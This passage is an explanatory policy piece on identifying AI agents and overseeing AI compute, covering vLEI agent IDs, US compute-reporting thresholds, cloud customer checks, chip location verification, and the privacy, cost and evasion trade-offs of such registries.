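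The Payment & Clearing Association of China has also called for "Know Your Agent" mechanisms, according to XBRL's *GLEIF makes the case for a shared identity layer in digital markets*. But the vLEI has competitors with existing customers. By GLEIF's own account, Visa and Mastercard have processed payments initiated by AI agents since December 2025. If each network keeps its own way of identifying agents, companies could end up with several incompatible codes for the same agent, much as banks had several codes for Lehman's companies.

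### Computing capacity

Training a leading model takes a large number of specialised chips, which are easier to count than copies of the model. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used amounts of computing to decide who had to report to the US government. A developer had to report a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The owner of a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections between them and could theoretically perform more than $10^{20}$ operations a second.

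At that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold for models in less than two weeks:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

Real training runs use only part of a chip's theoretical speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take about 29 days. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster report who could train such a model within weeks, but not whether they were doing so.

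President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports. The three state laws on AI use the same $10^{26}$ figure, but they do not require cluster owners to report.

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider, so a list of chip owners would not show who is using the chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order did not by itself remove their legal basis. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

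California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model. SB 53 does not require this.

Customer checks work poorly if each provider sees only its own sales. A developer that rents $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations from each of three providers stays below $10^{26}$ at each, but uses $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ in total. An authority could add up the three amounts if every provider recorded the customer's LEI. If the developer rented through three subsidiaries, the authority would also need to identify their parent company, which the LEI's parent data often do not name.

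Other proposals would track the chips themselves. A registry could record each chip's serial number and owner, with an update at every resale. A location check could then test whether the chip is where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time $t$ until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance $d$:

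$$d \leq \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the secret key or moving the part that holds it. The check does not show who is using the chip, because a customer in another country can rent it over the internet.

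In May 2025 members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips subject to export controls. In July the White House's AI plan recommended that officials explore the idea. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in its chips, and Nvidia denied that they had any such "backdoors". By the end of 2025 Congress had not passed the bill, and Nvidia was developing location software that customers could choose to install.

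### Privacy, cost, evasion and theft

An ID that stays with an agent across services also reveals a lot about the agent's user. Chan and colleagues compare this with the cookies that websites use to track visitors, and warn that governments could force companies to hand over users' names. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for purposes such as criminal investigations. An agent can also prove a single fact, such as that a payment is within its limit, without revealing the limit. Neither measure helps once a recipient has learned the user's name and passed it on.

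Small developers and people who run their own agents could be shut out of services that demand an ID. A company that wanted a vLEI would have to pay for both an LEI and the credential, and each vLEI issuer sets its own fees. Website owners once faced a similar problem with security certificates, until Let's Encrypt automated the process and made them free. But Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a website, which a computer can do, while checking a company and its officers takes more work. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use the services, perhaps at a slower rate.

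Determined criminals will avoid any of these systems by borrowing an ID, running an open-weight model on their own computers or renting chips in a country without checks. The usual reply is that IDs, like number plates, are useful even though thieves can steal them. This is fair for payments and telephone calls, where a bank or telephone company can turn away an agent without an ID. It is weaker for open-weight models, which people can run without asking anyone for access.

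Registers can also become targets. Chan and colleagues note that attackers could learn from leaked records of agents' activity which agents are worth hijacking and which services they use. A list of large clusters could help a spy work out where developers keep their most valuable weights. Authorities can reduce this danger by collecting less. A model registry needs only each model's fingerprint, from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. A register of computing clusters has to include their locations, so it is harder to make safe, although the largest data centres are difficult to hide anyway.
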